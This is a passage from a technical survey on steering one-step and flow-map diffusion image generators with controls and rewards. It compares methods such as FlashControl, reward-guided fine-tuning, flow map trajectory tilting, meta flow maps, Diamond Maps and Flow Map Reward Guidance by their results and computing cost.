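*FlashControl* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite route. It first trains a multi-step teacher that accepts the control, then distils that teacher into a one-step generator with DMD. The researchers tried several teachers based on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the same distillation recipe. A ControlNet teacher gave students that produced blurry images, with an FID of 47.15 for Canny edges. The best teacher learned the control in some of its own layers, rather than in a separate copy as ControlNet does, and its student scored 19.53.

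They blame ControlNet's two-part design, because the student has to learn both the generator and the correction that the copy adds in a single network evaluation. But the weights added by Luo and colleagues also use the ControlNet design, and they work well in one pass. The separate copy therefore seems to cause trouble in distillation, not in one-step generation as such.

In the main comparison, the finished one-step model scored 17.82 for Canny edges (lower is better), close to its 50-step teacher's 16.22 and better than joint distribution matching's 20.62. It generated an image in 0.043 seconds, compared with 2.17 seconds for a multi-step ControlNet. A single model handles six kinds of control.

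Late in training, the student began to ignore its starting noise and made nearly the same image every time for a given prompt and control. Nguyen and colleagues countered this with a loss that rewards differences between two images x and x′ made from different noises:

L = −‖x − x′‖ / ‖ε − ε′‖

On a PixArt-based version, this improved FID for all six controls, for example from 17.83 to 16.82 for Canny edges. The loss formula doesn't limit how far apart the images can move, although the paper describes the loss as bounded. Only the distillation loss limits that distance.

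### Training towards a reward

A generator trained to favor certain images needs no extra input, because the preference applies to every image it makes. Developers usually train such a preference into multi-step models by scoring finished images and adjusting the denoising steps that led to them. These methods need intermediate states that a one-step generator doesn't produce, as Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow*.

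Recent methods for one-step generators mostly aim at the same target. If p is the original distribution of images and R the reward, the new distribution should be

p*(x) ∝ p(x) exp(R(x)/τ)

A smaller τ gives the reward more influence. In the two-point data set with τ = 1, a reward of 1 for +1 and 0 for −1 shifts the target to 73 percent +1 and 27 percent −1.

Hwang and colleagues approach this target in small stages. In each stage, they weight the current generator's images by their exponentiated rewards and train the next generator to match the weighted distribution. A penalty on ‖G_new(ε) − G_old(ε)‖² keeps each image close to the one the previous generator made from the same noise. The reward is used only as a weight, so it doesn't have to be differentiable.

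They tested this on MeanFlow, with rewards such as the size of the compressed image file. On ImageNet, the average file grew from 31 to 47 kilobytes while FID worsened from 3.41 to 27.57. They argue that FID has to rise when the target is far from ordinary photographs, but FID can't distinguish the intended change from damage. An aesthetic score rose slightly. They did not test the method on text prompts.

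### A guidance network for a single step

Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, leave the generator's weights alone. Their starting point is a formula for the score (the direction of rising probability) of the new distribution:

new score = old score + ∇ log E[exp(R(x_0)/τ) | x_t]

The expectation averages the reward over all clean images that fit x_t. It doesn't average the images themselves, so blur is not a problem. The researchers train a small network to predict this average reward and add the gradient of the prediction's logarithm during generation. For a one-step generator, they train the network only at t = 1.

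The network raised SDXL-Turbo's one-step PickScore from 22.14 to 23.08. Running SDXL-Turbo in two steps without the network gave 22.64. Following the reward's gradient gave 22.34 with one method of estimating the gradient and 21.84 with another. The network takes up 72 megabytes, and training it took 92 GPU hours, compared with 234 and 4,800 for two methods that retrain the generator.

The reason it works so well is unclear, because the exact gradient at t = 1 is zero, as it is for guidance by the clean-image estimate. The network may use a trace of the image that many older noise schedules leave in the noisiest state. The gain may also come from a second training loss, which fits the network's gradient to preferred images.

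### Why a reward on the finished image is not enough

Developers can also add the reward directly to the distillation loss:

L = −E[R(G(ε))] + τ ∫ w(t) KL(p_t^G ‖ p_t) dt

The first term raises the reward of finished images, and the second is a penalty that keeps the generator close to the teacher. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two terms are mismatched. The reward acts only on clean images, while the penalty compares images after adding noise, and the noise hides what the generator has stopped producing.

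In the two-point data set, if the generator has stopped producing −1 altogether, its divergence from the teacher is 0.69 on clean images, 0.34 at t = 0.5 and only 0.03 at t = 0.8. On clean images, the penalty's slope grows without limit as the last −1s disappear, so dropping them all is never optimal. With added noise, the slope stays finite, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

Wu and colleagues trained small generators on a similar data set with two clusters, where the correct share for the rewarded cluster was again 73 percent. When they applied the reward only to the finished image, that share rose to nearly 100 percent. In their example, a τ above about 1.35 or a heavier penalty would have prevented the complete collapse, but the loss would still have had a target other than p*.

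Their remedy is to add noise to the target as well. The generator's noised images should match noised samples from p*, whose score is given by the same formula that Ouyang and colleagues use. To estimate the extra term, the training program takes a generated image, adds noise to it, and runs the frozen teacher from there several times in a few steps. It then averages the reward gradients of the K results:

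extra term ≈ (1/τ) Σ_k ω_k ∇R(x̂_0^(k)), with ω_k proportional to exp(R(x̂_0^(k))/τ)

Intermediate states thus return during training, where the teacher supplies them. The finished generator still needs only one evaluation. The table compares one-step versions of SDXL:

| Training | Reward acts on | PickScore | ImageReward | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMD2 | (no reward) | 22.3 | 0.83 | 13.7 |
| Diff-Instruct++ | Finished image | 22.4 | 0.92 | 19.0 |
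| Diff-Instruct* | Finished image | 23.1 | 1.01 | 18.9 |
| Diffused reward | All noise levels | 23.5 | 1.04 | 18.8 |
| Diffused reward, longer training | All noise levels | 23.9 | 1.10 | 20.6 |

The models in the last two rows were trained with PickScore as the reward, so ImageReward is the fairer test. The diffused reward gives somewhat higher scores than Diff-Instruct* at the same FID, but the difference is much smaller than in the two-cluster example. It also takes more compute to train, since every update involves 16 teacher evaluations. FID is still clearly worse than that of DMD2, the model this training started from.

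A correct target doesn't help if the reward is flawed. Wu and colleagues found that a very small τ made colours too strong and introduced errors in fine detail. In multi-step models, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a penalty for leaving the original distribution mostly delays such problems. At equal reward, runs with and without the penalty had similar faults. Training on several rewards together worked better, as it did in the search over starting noise.

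### Requests that come after training

A trained control accepts varied content, but only in the kind of input it was trained on. Users of an edge-controlled generator can draw any edges, but they can't give it a depth map unless a developer has trained it for depth. The original ControlNet needs separate training for each kind of condition, as *OmniControlNet* points out. *FlashControl* covers six kinds in one model but leaves combinations, such as depth and pose together, to future work. Luo and colleagues combined a reference picture with a layout control, using separately trained adapters, but they show only examples.

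Noise Consistency Training also needs a program that can extract the condition from an image. Such programs exist for edges and depth, but not for every condition a user might want.

A multi-step sampler can follow the gradient of a new goal without any training. With a one-step generator, a developer who relies on a trained control has to retrain it for each new goal, and training took 92 GPU hours even for the small guidance network. Concept Sliders carry over from SDXL to its distilled students without retraining, but someone has to make each slider first. The remaining option is to search for suitable starting noise at run time, which works with a new reward immediately but loses much of the speed.

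## Flow maps that restore access to intermediate times

A generator that has learned the flow map, which jumps between any two times on a trajectory, can also handle new requests without retraining. It can make an image in one evaluation, or it can stop at a chosen time, where a program corrects the state, and then jump to the end. The second option restores access to intermediate states but takes more than one step. The methods below don't steer a one-step generator that accepts only pure noise.

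In the two-point data set, a program that changes the state at t = 0.5 from 0.30 to −0.30 needs three evaluations of an exact flow map: one to reach 0.30, one to compute the output it would lead to, and one to finish the run from −0.30. An ordinary sampler would need many small steps.

The look-ahead is useful once a run has been corrected, because it shows the image the corrected run is heading toward. Without corrections, it shows the same image as a single jump from the starting noise. A program can also compute how changing the current state would change the predicted image, and use that to choose the next correction.

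### Three ways to look ahead

Three kinds of look-ahead from the state 0.3 at t = 0.5 each give a different result. Suppose a user prefers −1, and the reward is ln 4 (about 1.39) for −1 and 0 for +1.

| Look-ahead | Predicted image | Reward of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-image estimate | 0.54 | Depends on how the reward scores grey |
| Flow map | +1 | 0 |
| Random draw from the compatible clean images | +1 in 77 percent of draws, −1 in 23 percent | 0 or 1.39 |

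The right answer depends on the goal. Many methods aim for the same reward-weighted population as reward training, with old probabilities multiplied by e^R. Here that makes −1 four times as common as +1, so the target is 80 percent −1. For this goal, the relevant quantity is the value of the state:

V(x_t, t) = log E[exp(R(x_0)) | x_t]

The average covers all clean images compatible with x_t. In the example it is log(0.768 × 1 + 0.232 × 4), or about 0.53. The exponential of the value is proportional to how much more common the state x_t should become in the new population. Exact guidance therefore follows the value's gradient:

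v_guided = v(x_t, t) − (t / (1 − t)) ∇V(x_t, t)

This is the formula for classifier guidance at w = 1, with V in place of the classifier's log-probability. In the example, it moves the clean-image estimate from 0.54 to −0.09. With exact guidance throughout, a run from 0.37 would end at −1. Only the top 20 percent of starting noise, values above 0.84, would still lead to +1.

The flow map's endpoint has zero reward and zero gradient. It correctly predicts what the deterministic run will produce if left alone, but it leaves out the 23 percent of compatible images that are −1, which provide all of the reward. The clean-image estimate includes them only by blending them into a grey value that the reward may not have been designed to score. If the reward changes linearly between the two data points, the estimate scores 0.32, still well below the value.

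This is why researchers developed random look-aheads. Their estimates approach the value only gradually as the number of draws increases, because the logarithm of an average over a few draws tends to be too low. In the example, one draw gives 0.32 on average and four draws give 0.46.

### A sharp preview at every step

Even a deterministic flow map is a clear improvement on the blurry estimate. Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, introduced Flow Map Trajectory Tilting, which follows many runs at once. Each run takes small steps with some fresh noise, and the flow map supplies the look-ahead. For a step of length h:

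x_(t−h) = x_t − h v + h κ_t [s + (1 − t) ∇R(Φ(x_t, t, 0))] + √(2 κ_t h) δ

Here s is the score (the direction of rising probability), δ is fresh Gaussian noise, and κ_t sets how much of that noise is added. Without the reward term, this is an ordinary random sampler. The factor 1 − t gives the reward more weight as the noise disappears.

Following the gradient does not by itself produce the reward-weighted population, because the runs have too little time to adjust. Sabour and colleagues correct for this by giving each run a weight W:

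log W = ∫_0^1 R(Φ(x_t, t, 0)) dt

This is the average reward of the look-aheads during the run. With other kinds of look-ahead, the weight also involves derivatives of the reward along the path. From time to time, the program deletes runs with low weights and copies runs with high ones. Sabour and colleagues prove that the weighted runs represent the target population exactly if the flow map is smooth, but the two-point data set doesn't have a smooth flow map.

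One test of the weights used a toy problem in which a reward turns a ring of points into a zigzag. With 10,000 runs of 500 steps each, the flow map recovered the zigzag with only six rounds of deleting and copying runs. The clean-image estimate needed more than 150 rounds, after which the remaining runs had collapsed into blobs.

For images, the researchers instead used a search, in which they kept the runs with the highest rewards without trying to match a population. They distilled FLUX Dev into a four-step flow map, which took about four hours on eight A100 chips. The reward came from a vision-language model that was shown each image and asked whether the prompt was a correct caption for it. A different, larger model then judged the results on UniGenBench++, a benchmark of 600 prompts with four images each.

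| Method | Evaluations per prompt | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX Dev | 180 | 61.8 |
| Flow map, no search | 16 | 58.2 |
| FLUX Dev, selection from 256 images | 11,520 | 73.8 |
| Tilting with the clean-image estimate | 11,520 | 72.9 |
| Tilting with a one-step flow map | 3,840 | 74.9 |
| Tilting with a two-step flow map | 6,720 | 75.6 |

Steering with the blurry estimate did slightly worse than generating many images and selecting the best, while steering with the flow map did slightly better using a third of the compute. The largest effect was on text in images. Distillation had lowered the flow map's text score from 30 to under 4 percent, and tilting raised it to 47 percent.

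Selection is a stronger alternative to tilting than the table suggests. When Sabour and colleagues generated many images with FLUX-schnell and kept the best, they got the highest overall score without changing any intermediate states. They suggest that FLUX-schnell trades variety for quality, which suits this benchmark. Selection can only find images that the generator already makes reasonably often. Tilting succeeded on some rarer requests where the other methods they tried failed, such as a clock showing exactly 4:45 or a scene confined to a keyhole-shaped area, but the evidence is a set of example pictures.

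On GenEval, tilting raised the flow map's score from 0.62 to 0.79, while a ReNO-style search over the same flow map's starting noise scored 0.71. The clean-image estimate scored 0.75, but with a quarter of the evaluations. A better-controlled comparison, which replaced the flow map's look-ahead with four steps of an ordinary sampler and used the same amount of compute, also scored 0.75.

### Drawing many finished images from one state

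To estimate the value, a program needs several different clean images from the same noisy state. It could run a random sampler to the end several times, but it would have to do so at every step. Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*, train a network M that draws such an image in one evaluation:

x_0^(i) = M(δ_i; x_t, t)

Each new noise array δ_i gives a new image. In the two-point case, an exact M would return +1 for 77 percent of noise arrays and −1 for the rest.

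To train M, the program takes an image x_0 and adds noise to it twice, independently. One noisy copy, x_t, serves as the context. The other, y_s, is the one that the network learns to denoise:

L = E‖v_M(y_s, s; x_t, t) − (ε′ − x_0)‖²

ε′ is the noise in y_s. Among all the training pairs that share a given x_t, each image x_0 appears exactly as often as it should among the clean images compatible with x_t. The learned velocity therefore carries pure noise to a random compatible image. A second loss, of the kind that trains ordinary flow maps, teaches the network to cover that path in one jump.

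An existing diffusion model can also act as the teacher, through a technique called GLASS Flows. Two noisy copies of the same image carry as much information as one cleaner copy, so the teacher can denoise a suitable average of the two. If g(t) = t²/(1 − t)² is the ratio of noise to signal, the cleaner copy has the time t* for which

1/g(t*) = 1/g(s) + 1/g(t)

Two copies at t = 0.5, for instance, are worth one at about t = 0.41.

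Once M is trained, a steered run repeats these steps until t = 0:

1. Draw N clean images from the current state with M.
2. Score them, and give image i the weight w_i = exp(R_i) / Σ exp(R_j).
3. Estimate the value's gradient as Σ w_i ∇R(x_0^(i)), where each gradient runs back through M to x_t.
4. Take a small step with the guided velocity.

If the reward has no gradient, the program can use the weighted average of the images, Σ w_i x_0^(i), as the guided clean-image estimate. In the two-point case, with many draws this estimate comes to the exact answer, −0.09. With four draws it averages 0.14, and with one draw there is no guidance.

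Potaptchik and colleagues tested whether the method gets proportions right by using a generator of handwritten digits to produce a prescribed mixture. Guidance with the clean-image estimate produced far too many of the most common digit. The new method came closer to the requested mixture as N grew, and worked much better with gradients than without. The researchers also proved that the error shrinks as the number of steps and draws increases, but the constant in their bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the bound guarantees little for images.

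On ImageNet, they started from a deterministic flow map with an FID of 2.16 in one step and 1.51 in four. Turning it into a meta flow map raised these to 3.72 and 1.97, so the random look-aheads reduced image quality somewhat. They then steered images of tabby cats towards a prompt for a high-quality photograph of one. With a single draw per step, the average reward was higher than that of the best of 1,000 unsteered images, under each of three reward models and with less than a hundredth of the evaluations. Steering by one reward model did not lower the scores from the others. But the steering test covered only one class and one prompt, with 128 images per method.

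The single-draw result is also weak evidence for the theory. With one draw, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the program follows the gradient of the reward at a random compatible image. This evidently raises the reward, but that gradient is not an estimate of the value's gradient.

### Making an ordinary flow map random

In *Diamond Maps*, Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed the same kind of network at the same time, also with GLASS Flows as the teacher. They found that it can draw the next intermediate state as well as a finished image. Stopping the inner denoising process early and combining the result with x_t gives a correct random step from t to a less noisy time. This worked better than drawing a finished image and adding noise again, which requires a longer jump and so accumulates more error.

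Their other design, the weighted Diamond Map, needs no new training. It adds some noise to the current state, which takes it back to a noisier time t′, and then uses an ordinary flow map to jump to the end:

x_t′ = a x_t + √(t′² − a² t²) δ, with a = (1 − t′) / (1 − t)

Different noise δ can now lead to different images, but not in the right proportions. From the state 0.3 at t = 0.5, 77 percent of draws should give +1. Going back to t′ = 0.51 gives +1 in 98 percent of draws, going back to 0.6 gives it in 70 percent, and going back to 0.8 gives it in 56 percent.

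To correct this, Holderrieth and colleagues add a term to the reward of each drawn image z:

−‖x_t − (1 − t) z‖² / (2t²)

The term is high if x_t is a plausible noisy version of z. It is −0.08 when z is +1 and −1.28 when z is −1. The difference of 1.2 is the logarithm of the correct odds, 77 to 23. If the procedure also corrects for how often it draws each image, its estimate of the value's gradient becomes exact as the number of draws grows. The correction also helps keep images realistic. In a demonstration with a reward for blueness, the uncorrected method turned nearly the whole image blue, while the corrected one kept a recognizable scene.

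The text-to-image experiments use a simplified version. In a large latent, the correction terms would outweigh the reward, so the researchers weight the draws by the reward alone and rescale each part of the gradient to the same length. They also return the highest-scoring image from the whole run. The proof doesn't apply to this version, so the only support for it is experimental.

On SANA-Sprint, the method raised the GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.83 in 10 seconds per image, while ReNO reached 0.81 in 30 seconds. On a flow map distilled from FLUX Dev, it raised the score from 0.57 to 0.79, compared with 0.75 for selecting the best of many images. It used 64 draws at each of ten guided steps, for a total of about 1,300 evaluations. Guidance with the deterministic flow map peaked at 0.74 and got worse with more steps. However, that baseline followed only one run at a time, and Sabour and colleagues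 had reached 0.79 with a population of runs.

*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* classifies meta flow maps and Diamond Maps as stochastic flow maps. It also describes a variant that takes as input the actual noise a random sampler adds between two times. This variant reproduces individual runs of the sampler, while the other maps reproduce only the distribution of results.

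### One run under control

All these methods either follow many runs or make many draws. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Flow*, give up the reward-weighted population and ask instead how best to steer a single deterministic run. If u_t is the push added to the state at time t, they minimize

∫_0^1 ‖u_t‖² / (2λ) dt − R(x_0)

The integral is the effort spent on pushing, and a larger λ makes effort cheaper. The best push at any moment turns out to be λ times the gradient of the reward at the run's final image. But the final image depends on all the pushes still to come, which the program doesn't know yet. Huang and colleagues therefore use the endpoint that the run would reach without any further pushes:

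u_t = λ ∇R(Φ(x_t, t, 0))

The error is of order λ² for small λ. For any λ, this is also the best push if the program can intervene only once, for an instant, during the run.

The resulting method, Flow Map Reward Guidance, works as follows:

1. Jump from the current time t to the next time r with the flow map.
2. Look ahead from x_r to the finished image, and compute the push u from its reward.
3. Add (t − r) u to the state. Repeat the look-ahead and the push if there is computing time left.
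4. Continue from r. After a chosen stopping time, jump straight to the end.

Several older methods are special cases of this approach. Applying all the pushes at t = 1 gives a search over the starting noise, as in ReNO. Replacing the flow map with one Euler step gives the usual guidance with the clean-image estimate.

On GenEval, the method raised a FLUX flow map's score from 0.67 to 0.77 with 20 evaluations and to 0.80 with 100. Flow Map Trajectory Tilting also scored 0.77 in this comparison, but with 1,400 evaluations. The detector that computes the score is separate from the four reward models that steered the images, so a higher score is unlikely to come only from exploiting flaws in those models.

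The best results came from guiding only the first quarter of the run, from t = 1 to t = 0.75. Without this limit, the images had visible artefacts. This fits the earlier evidence that layout, which affects GenEval scores, can be changed mainly early in a run.

A version that needs less computation skips the gradient through the flow map and applies the reward's gradient at the finished image directly to the noisy state. This works well for repairing damaged photographs, where the reward measures how closely the result matches the known pixels. On blurred pictures of dogs, it reached an FID of 23.1, against 36.8 for the best earlier method, and it remained competitive with as few as three evaluations. With preference rewards, it did worse than the full version, scoring 0.77 instead of 0.80 on GenEval with 100 evaluations. Huang and colleagues explain this geometrically. The gradient through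 the flow map removes changes that would lead away from realistic images, while the direct gradient keeps them, and a learned reward may favour those changes.

### A reweighted population or a better image

Sabour, Potaptchik and Holderrieth all start from the reward-weighted population, while Huang and colleagues consider it the wrong target for a single run. The two goals lead to different images even if every calculation is exact. In the two-point example, reweighting requires 80 percent of samples to be −1. The control formulation treats each run separately. A run that starts just above zero needs only a small push to reach −1, so the reward justifies the push, while a run that starts far above zero stays at +1. The resulting share of −1 samples depends on λ and need not be 80 percent.

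Mammadov, Huang and colleagues prove this in general in *WTF?!* (2026). The optimal control moves each starting noise to the image with the best balance of reward and effort for that run. Reweighting preserves the relative frequencies of equally rewarded images, but control can favour those that are easier to reach. The two views are still closely related, because the control problem is the limit of the random version as its noise shrinks to zero.

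How much variety each approach preserves can be worked out when the images follow a bell curve and the reward is −‖x − a‖², which falls with distance from a target a. Huang and colleagues give formulas for reweighting and control. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, add one for guidance with a single random look-ahead. For a starting variance of 1 and λ = 1, the formulas give:

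| Method | Variance that remains |
|---|---|
| Exact reweighting | 33% |
| One random look-ahead per step | 14% |
| Exact control | 6% |
| Flow Map Reward Guidance without early stopping | 0.2% |

At the same λ, Flow Map Reward Guidance also achieves the highest reward of the methods Huang and colleagues compare. The loss of variety may not matter to a user who wants one excellent picture, but it would be a serious error for someone who needs a representative sample, as in some scientific uses.

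The table also shows that random look-aheads fall well short of their own target. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the possible improvement from extra draws grows very slowly in this setting, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. They conclude that the approximation alone produces over-optimized images, so a flawed reward model isn't needed to explain them.

Choosing between separate kinds of image is harder still. Dandapanthula and Boffi consider two clusters with a constant reward on each side, similar to the two-point example. Exact guidance would send 80 percent of runs to the better side, but guidance by reward gradients sends only 50 percent there with any finite number of draws, because the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Generating two complete images and keeping the better one raises the share to 75 percent, and generating three raises it to 88 percent.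 The gradient-free average of Potaptchik and colleagues can move runs from one cluster to the other in this example, although it did worse than gradients in their experiments on digits.

Researchers also disagree about when to weaken guidance. To prevent over-optimization, Dandapanthula and Boffi reduce its strength early in the run, to a third in the bell-curve example, and let it rise towards the end. Huang and colleagues guide at the start and then stop. Both remedies reduce the total guidance, but weak early guidance leaves the layout mostly to the generator, while stopping early leaves the detail to it.

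Dandapanthula and Boffi note that other researchers have proved exact reweighting computationally intractable in general, even for some quadratic rewards. The image experiments rarely attempt it. Sabour and colleagues search for high rewards instead, and Holderrieth and colleagues keep the best image they find. Benchmarks such as GenEval score individual images, so they favour methods that maximize a reward, regardless of the theory behind them. Only the tests with known proportions, such as the digit mixture, can show whether a method reweights correctly. In those tests, random look-aheads clearly beat the clean-image estimate.

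### What the flow map has to provide

Huang and colleagues point out that large, high-quality flow maps are still much rarer than ordinary flow models. Their experiments and those of Holderrieth and colleagues rely on the same public release of flow maps distilled from FLUX Dev. The distillation by Sabour and colleagues took four hours, which suggests that this shortage needn't last, at least for developers with access to the original model's weights.

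The flow map's quality is a harder problem to solve. If its endpoint is wrong, so are the reward and its gradient. Holderrieth and colleagues attribute part of the remaining error in their results to the gap between distilled models and their teachers. In their tests, the unguided FLUX flow map scored 0.57 on GenEval, compared with 0.68 for FLUX Dev. Huang and colleagues measured 0.67 for a flow map from the same release, with different settings, so small differences between the papers' final scores mean little. In Sabour and colleagues' experiments, a one-step look-ahead still produced most of the gain, and a second step added less than a point.

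Looking ahead cannot make up for a poor reward. Sabour and colleagues had to word their yes-or-no questions in detail because the search exploited any loophole in them. Holderrieth and colleagues warn that their estimates become very noisy when the generator almost never produces images with a high reward. Memory can also be a limit, since the stronger version of Flow Map Reward Guidance runs the gradient through the whole generator and needs about 48 gigabytes for 512-pixel images.

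Further training can also break the link between long and short jumps. When Mammadov and colleagues trained a flow map directly on the reward of its finished images, the long jumps produced images with higher reward, but the velocity at intermediate times did not follow the same path. Stopping such a model halfway would give a state on a different trajectory from the one-step image. They avoided this by training the velocity to follow the gradient of the control problem's value function, using the flow map for the look-aheads. On ImageNet, the resulting model's one-step images match the quality of its 50-step images.

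## Speed against control at equal computing cost

Stopping a flow map partway to correct a run takes more evaluations than jumping straight to the image. Searching over the starting noise of a one-step generator multiplies the computation even more. A fair comparison measures how well each method meets a goal with the same amount of computing. Step counts are a poor substitute because a "one-step" method may run its generator fifty times.

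An image that nobody steers and an image that somebody steers have different costs. If a user steers a share p of their images, the average cost per image is

C = (1 − p) C_plain + p C_steered

A one-step generator always wins on C_plain. How much of that lead survives depends on p and on C_steered.

### Counting forward passes

One network evaluation is one forward pass. A gradient also needs a backward pass, back through the layers, which by the usual rule takes as much computation as two forward passes. An evaluation with a gradient therefore takes as much as three. The table assumes networks of the same size and leaves out the reward model.

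| Method | Calculation | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One-step generator, no steering | 1 | 1 |
| One-step generator with a learned noise correction | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| 8-step sampler, gradient correction at every step | 8 × 3 | 24 |
| 50-step sampler, no steering | 50 | 50 |
| 50-step sampler, gradient correction at the first 12 steps | 50 + 12 × 2 | 74 |
| 50-step sampler, gradient correction at every step | 50 × 3 | 150 |
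| One-step generator, 50 rounds of noise search | 50 × 3 | 150 |
| 50-step sampler, 50 rounds of noise search | 50 × 50 × 3 | 7,500 |

Without steering, the one-step generator uses one-fiftieth as much compute as the 50-step sampler. With 50 rounds of noise search, it uses as much as correcting the sampler at every step, so a user who steers every image saves no compute. If the user steers only one image in ten, the one-step generator averages 15.9 forward passes per image, compared with 60 for the sampler.

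The factor of two for a backward pass comes from training, where the software also computes how to change the weights. Steering does not change the weights, so the real factor is lower, but this applies to both methods and they still use equal compute. Classifier-free guidance can make the sampler use more. If it has to run its network twice at every step, its 150 forward passes become 300, while distilled generators often have this guidance built in.

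An 8-step sampler is another competitor, besides the 50-step one. With a correction at every step, it uses as much computation as eight rounds of noise search. Eight corrections may achieve less than fifty, and equal computation doesn't imply equal results in the other rows either. Comparing the results requires experiments.

### What a search costs in practice

In *CARINOX*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) timed one-step generators on an H100 chip with and without a noise search. Three generators made an image in 0.12 to 0.25 seconds without the search and in 20 to 30 seconds with ReNO's 50 rounds, so steering made them 120 to 210 times slower. This is close to the estimate of 150, but partly by luck, because the measured times include the decoder and the reward networks.

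Their own method starts from five different noises, runs 50 rounds on each and keeps the best result. It takes 60 seconds on SD-Turbo and needs 33 gigabytes of memory, compared with 10 for plain generation. The reward networks that answer questions about the image are slow and large. The gains levelled off after about 50 rounds and five noises.

### Cheaper ways to steer

A search that needs fewer rounds recovers some of the lost speed. In *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, Hwang and Sung (2026) project each gradient, before applying it, onto a set of arrays with the statistics of white noise, including the lack of correlation between neighbouring positions. The noise then moves only in directions that keep it looking like noise, which allows faster progress. On FLUX, their search reached a comparable aesthetic score in 30 percent of the time needed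 by the best earlier method of keeping the noise ordinary. The same saving would cut a 50-round search from 150 forward passes to 45.

*Noise-Level Diffusion Guidance* (2025) adjusts the noise using only forward passes and needs no reward network. In a comparison, it took 1.11 seconds per image, while ReNO took 9.23. But without a reward, a user can presumably direct it only towards something the generator already represents, such as the prompt, and not towards an arbitrary goal.

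Learning the correction in advance saves the most computing time per image. LeNO does this with one extra evaluation per image. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) also trains a network to choose the noise, without using reward gradients. However, the guidance network that Ouyang and colleagues built for SDXL-Turbo took 92 GPU hours to train, while a noise search on that generator takes about 30 seconds. If the chips are comparable and both methods work equally well, training takes less total computing time than searching after about 11,000 images with the same goal. For a goal that someone wants to try only once, the search takes far less.

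### The case that one step makes control easier

Some researchers see the single evaluation as an advantage for control. Kasaei and colleagues repeat the point that a gradient passes more cleanly through one evaluation than through a long chain of them. They are clearly right about searches over the starting noise, as ReNO showed by far outperforming a noise search on a 50-step model.

However, correcting a sampler partway doesn't require a gradient through the whole chain. A gradient from a score on the clean-image estimate, or on a flow map's look-ahead, passes through only one network evaluation. The argument therefore justifies using a one-step generator for a noise search, but not choosing a noise search over midway corrections. The one-step gradient does have another advantage, since it is computed on the finished image rather than on a blurry average.

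The case is stronger for discrete data, such as text, where a generator chooses each element from a fixed list. These choices are random, and a gradient can't pass through them without some approximation. A multi-step generator needs the approximation at every step, but *Coupling Models for One-Step Discrete Generation* needs it only at the output. Its generator G turns a Gaussian array z into a list of scores ℓ, called logits, for every position, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Classifier-free guidance then becomes

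ℓ_guided = ℓ_plain + s (ℓ_label − ℓ_plain)

The same exaggeration failed on finished images, where it turned −1 and +1 into −3. Logits don't have this problem, because any logits give valid probabilities. Suppose the plain generator gives black and white equal probability, and the label raises the logit for black by 2. Black is then 88 percent likely, and with s = 2 it becomes 98 percent likely. The output is still either black or white, both of which occur in the data.

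The guidance experiment used handwritten digits made of black and white pixels, which the generator treats as discrete symbols. The comparison model was a masked diffusion model, which starts with all pixels hidden and fills them in over many steps.

| Type of control | Generator | Evaluations | FID | Correct digit | Seconds per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | Multi-step | 512 | 8.72 | 99.8% | 357 |
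| | One-step | 2 | 5.64 | 99.1% | 1.7 |
| Gradient of a classifier | Multi-step | 256 | 7.95 | 97.2% | 245 |
| | One-step | 6 | 5.26 | 98.5% | 13.2 |
| Training towards a reward | Multi-step | 256 | 8.82 | 99.7% | 203 |
| | One-step | 1 | 5.09 | 99.5% | 0.6 |

The one-step generator keeps most of its speed advantage even when it needs gradients. Six evaluations with a gradient in each would take as much computation as 18 forward passes, far fewer than 256. Its network also had a third as many parameters, so the difference in seconds isn't entirely due to the number of steps. The gap in FID may have little to do with guidance, because without guidance the one-step model already scored better than a masked diffusion model with 64 steps (5.50 against 7.01).

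The paper also covers text and DNA, but tests guidance only on the digits. On DNA, the best 100-step methods performed much better than the one-step generator even without guidance. The digit result shows that a one-step generator can be easy to steer when its output is a list of probabilities, which an ordinary image generator doesn't provide.

### Equal steering times on a robot

*OneSteer* (2026), a paper on robot motion, contains the closest comparison of one-step and multi-step steering. Its generator turns noise, the robot's current state and a recorded movement into a plan for about the next second. To make the robot duck under a bar, a program computes how far the planned body overlaps with the bar, then uses the gradient of that overlap to change the generator's input. For comparison, the researchers also trained an ordinary flow-matching version of the model on the same data and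 steered it at each of its two or four steps.

Without steering, planning took 3.9 milliseconds with one evaluation of the one-step generator, 5.3 with two flow-matching steps and 8.3 with four. With steering, the difference disappeared:

| Generator | Gradient updates | Milliseconds | Crossed a hurdle | Cleared a 1.25 m bar | Reached a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, second of two evaluations steered | 2 | 10.9–13.3 | 68% | 90% | 57% |
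| Two-step | 2 | 10.8–13.4 | 71% | 82% | 60% |
| One-step, both of two evaluations steered | 4 | 17.6–20.5 | 66% | 84% | 54% |
| Four-step | 4 | 17.9–21.1 | 67% | 70% | 73% |

The one-step generator did better under the bar, while the four-step generator did better at reaching. The one-step generator also produced smoother motion. When the task was to reach for a target, steering raised a measure of jerkiness by half for the one-step generator and more than doubled it for the two-step generator.

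The "one-step" rows, however, use two evaluations. The first drafts a plan, the program mixes the draft with fresh noise at t = 0.8, and the second starts from that mixture, which is an intermediate state. When the researchers steered a single evaluation from pure noise, the robot cleared the bar in 76 percent of runs instead of 90, crossed the hurdle in 58 percent instead of 68, and reached the target in 43 percent instead of 57. The intermediate state was therefore useful here, and it added almost no time, since the single evaluation still took 13.0 milliseconds for the bar.

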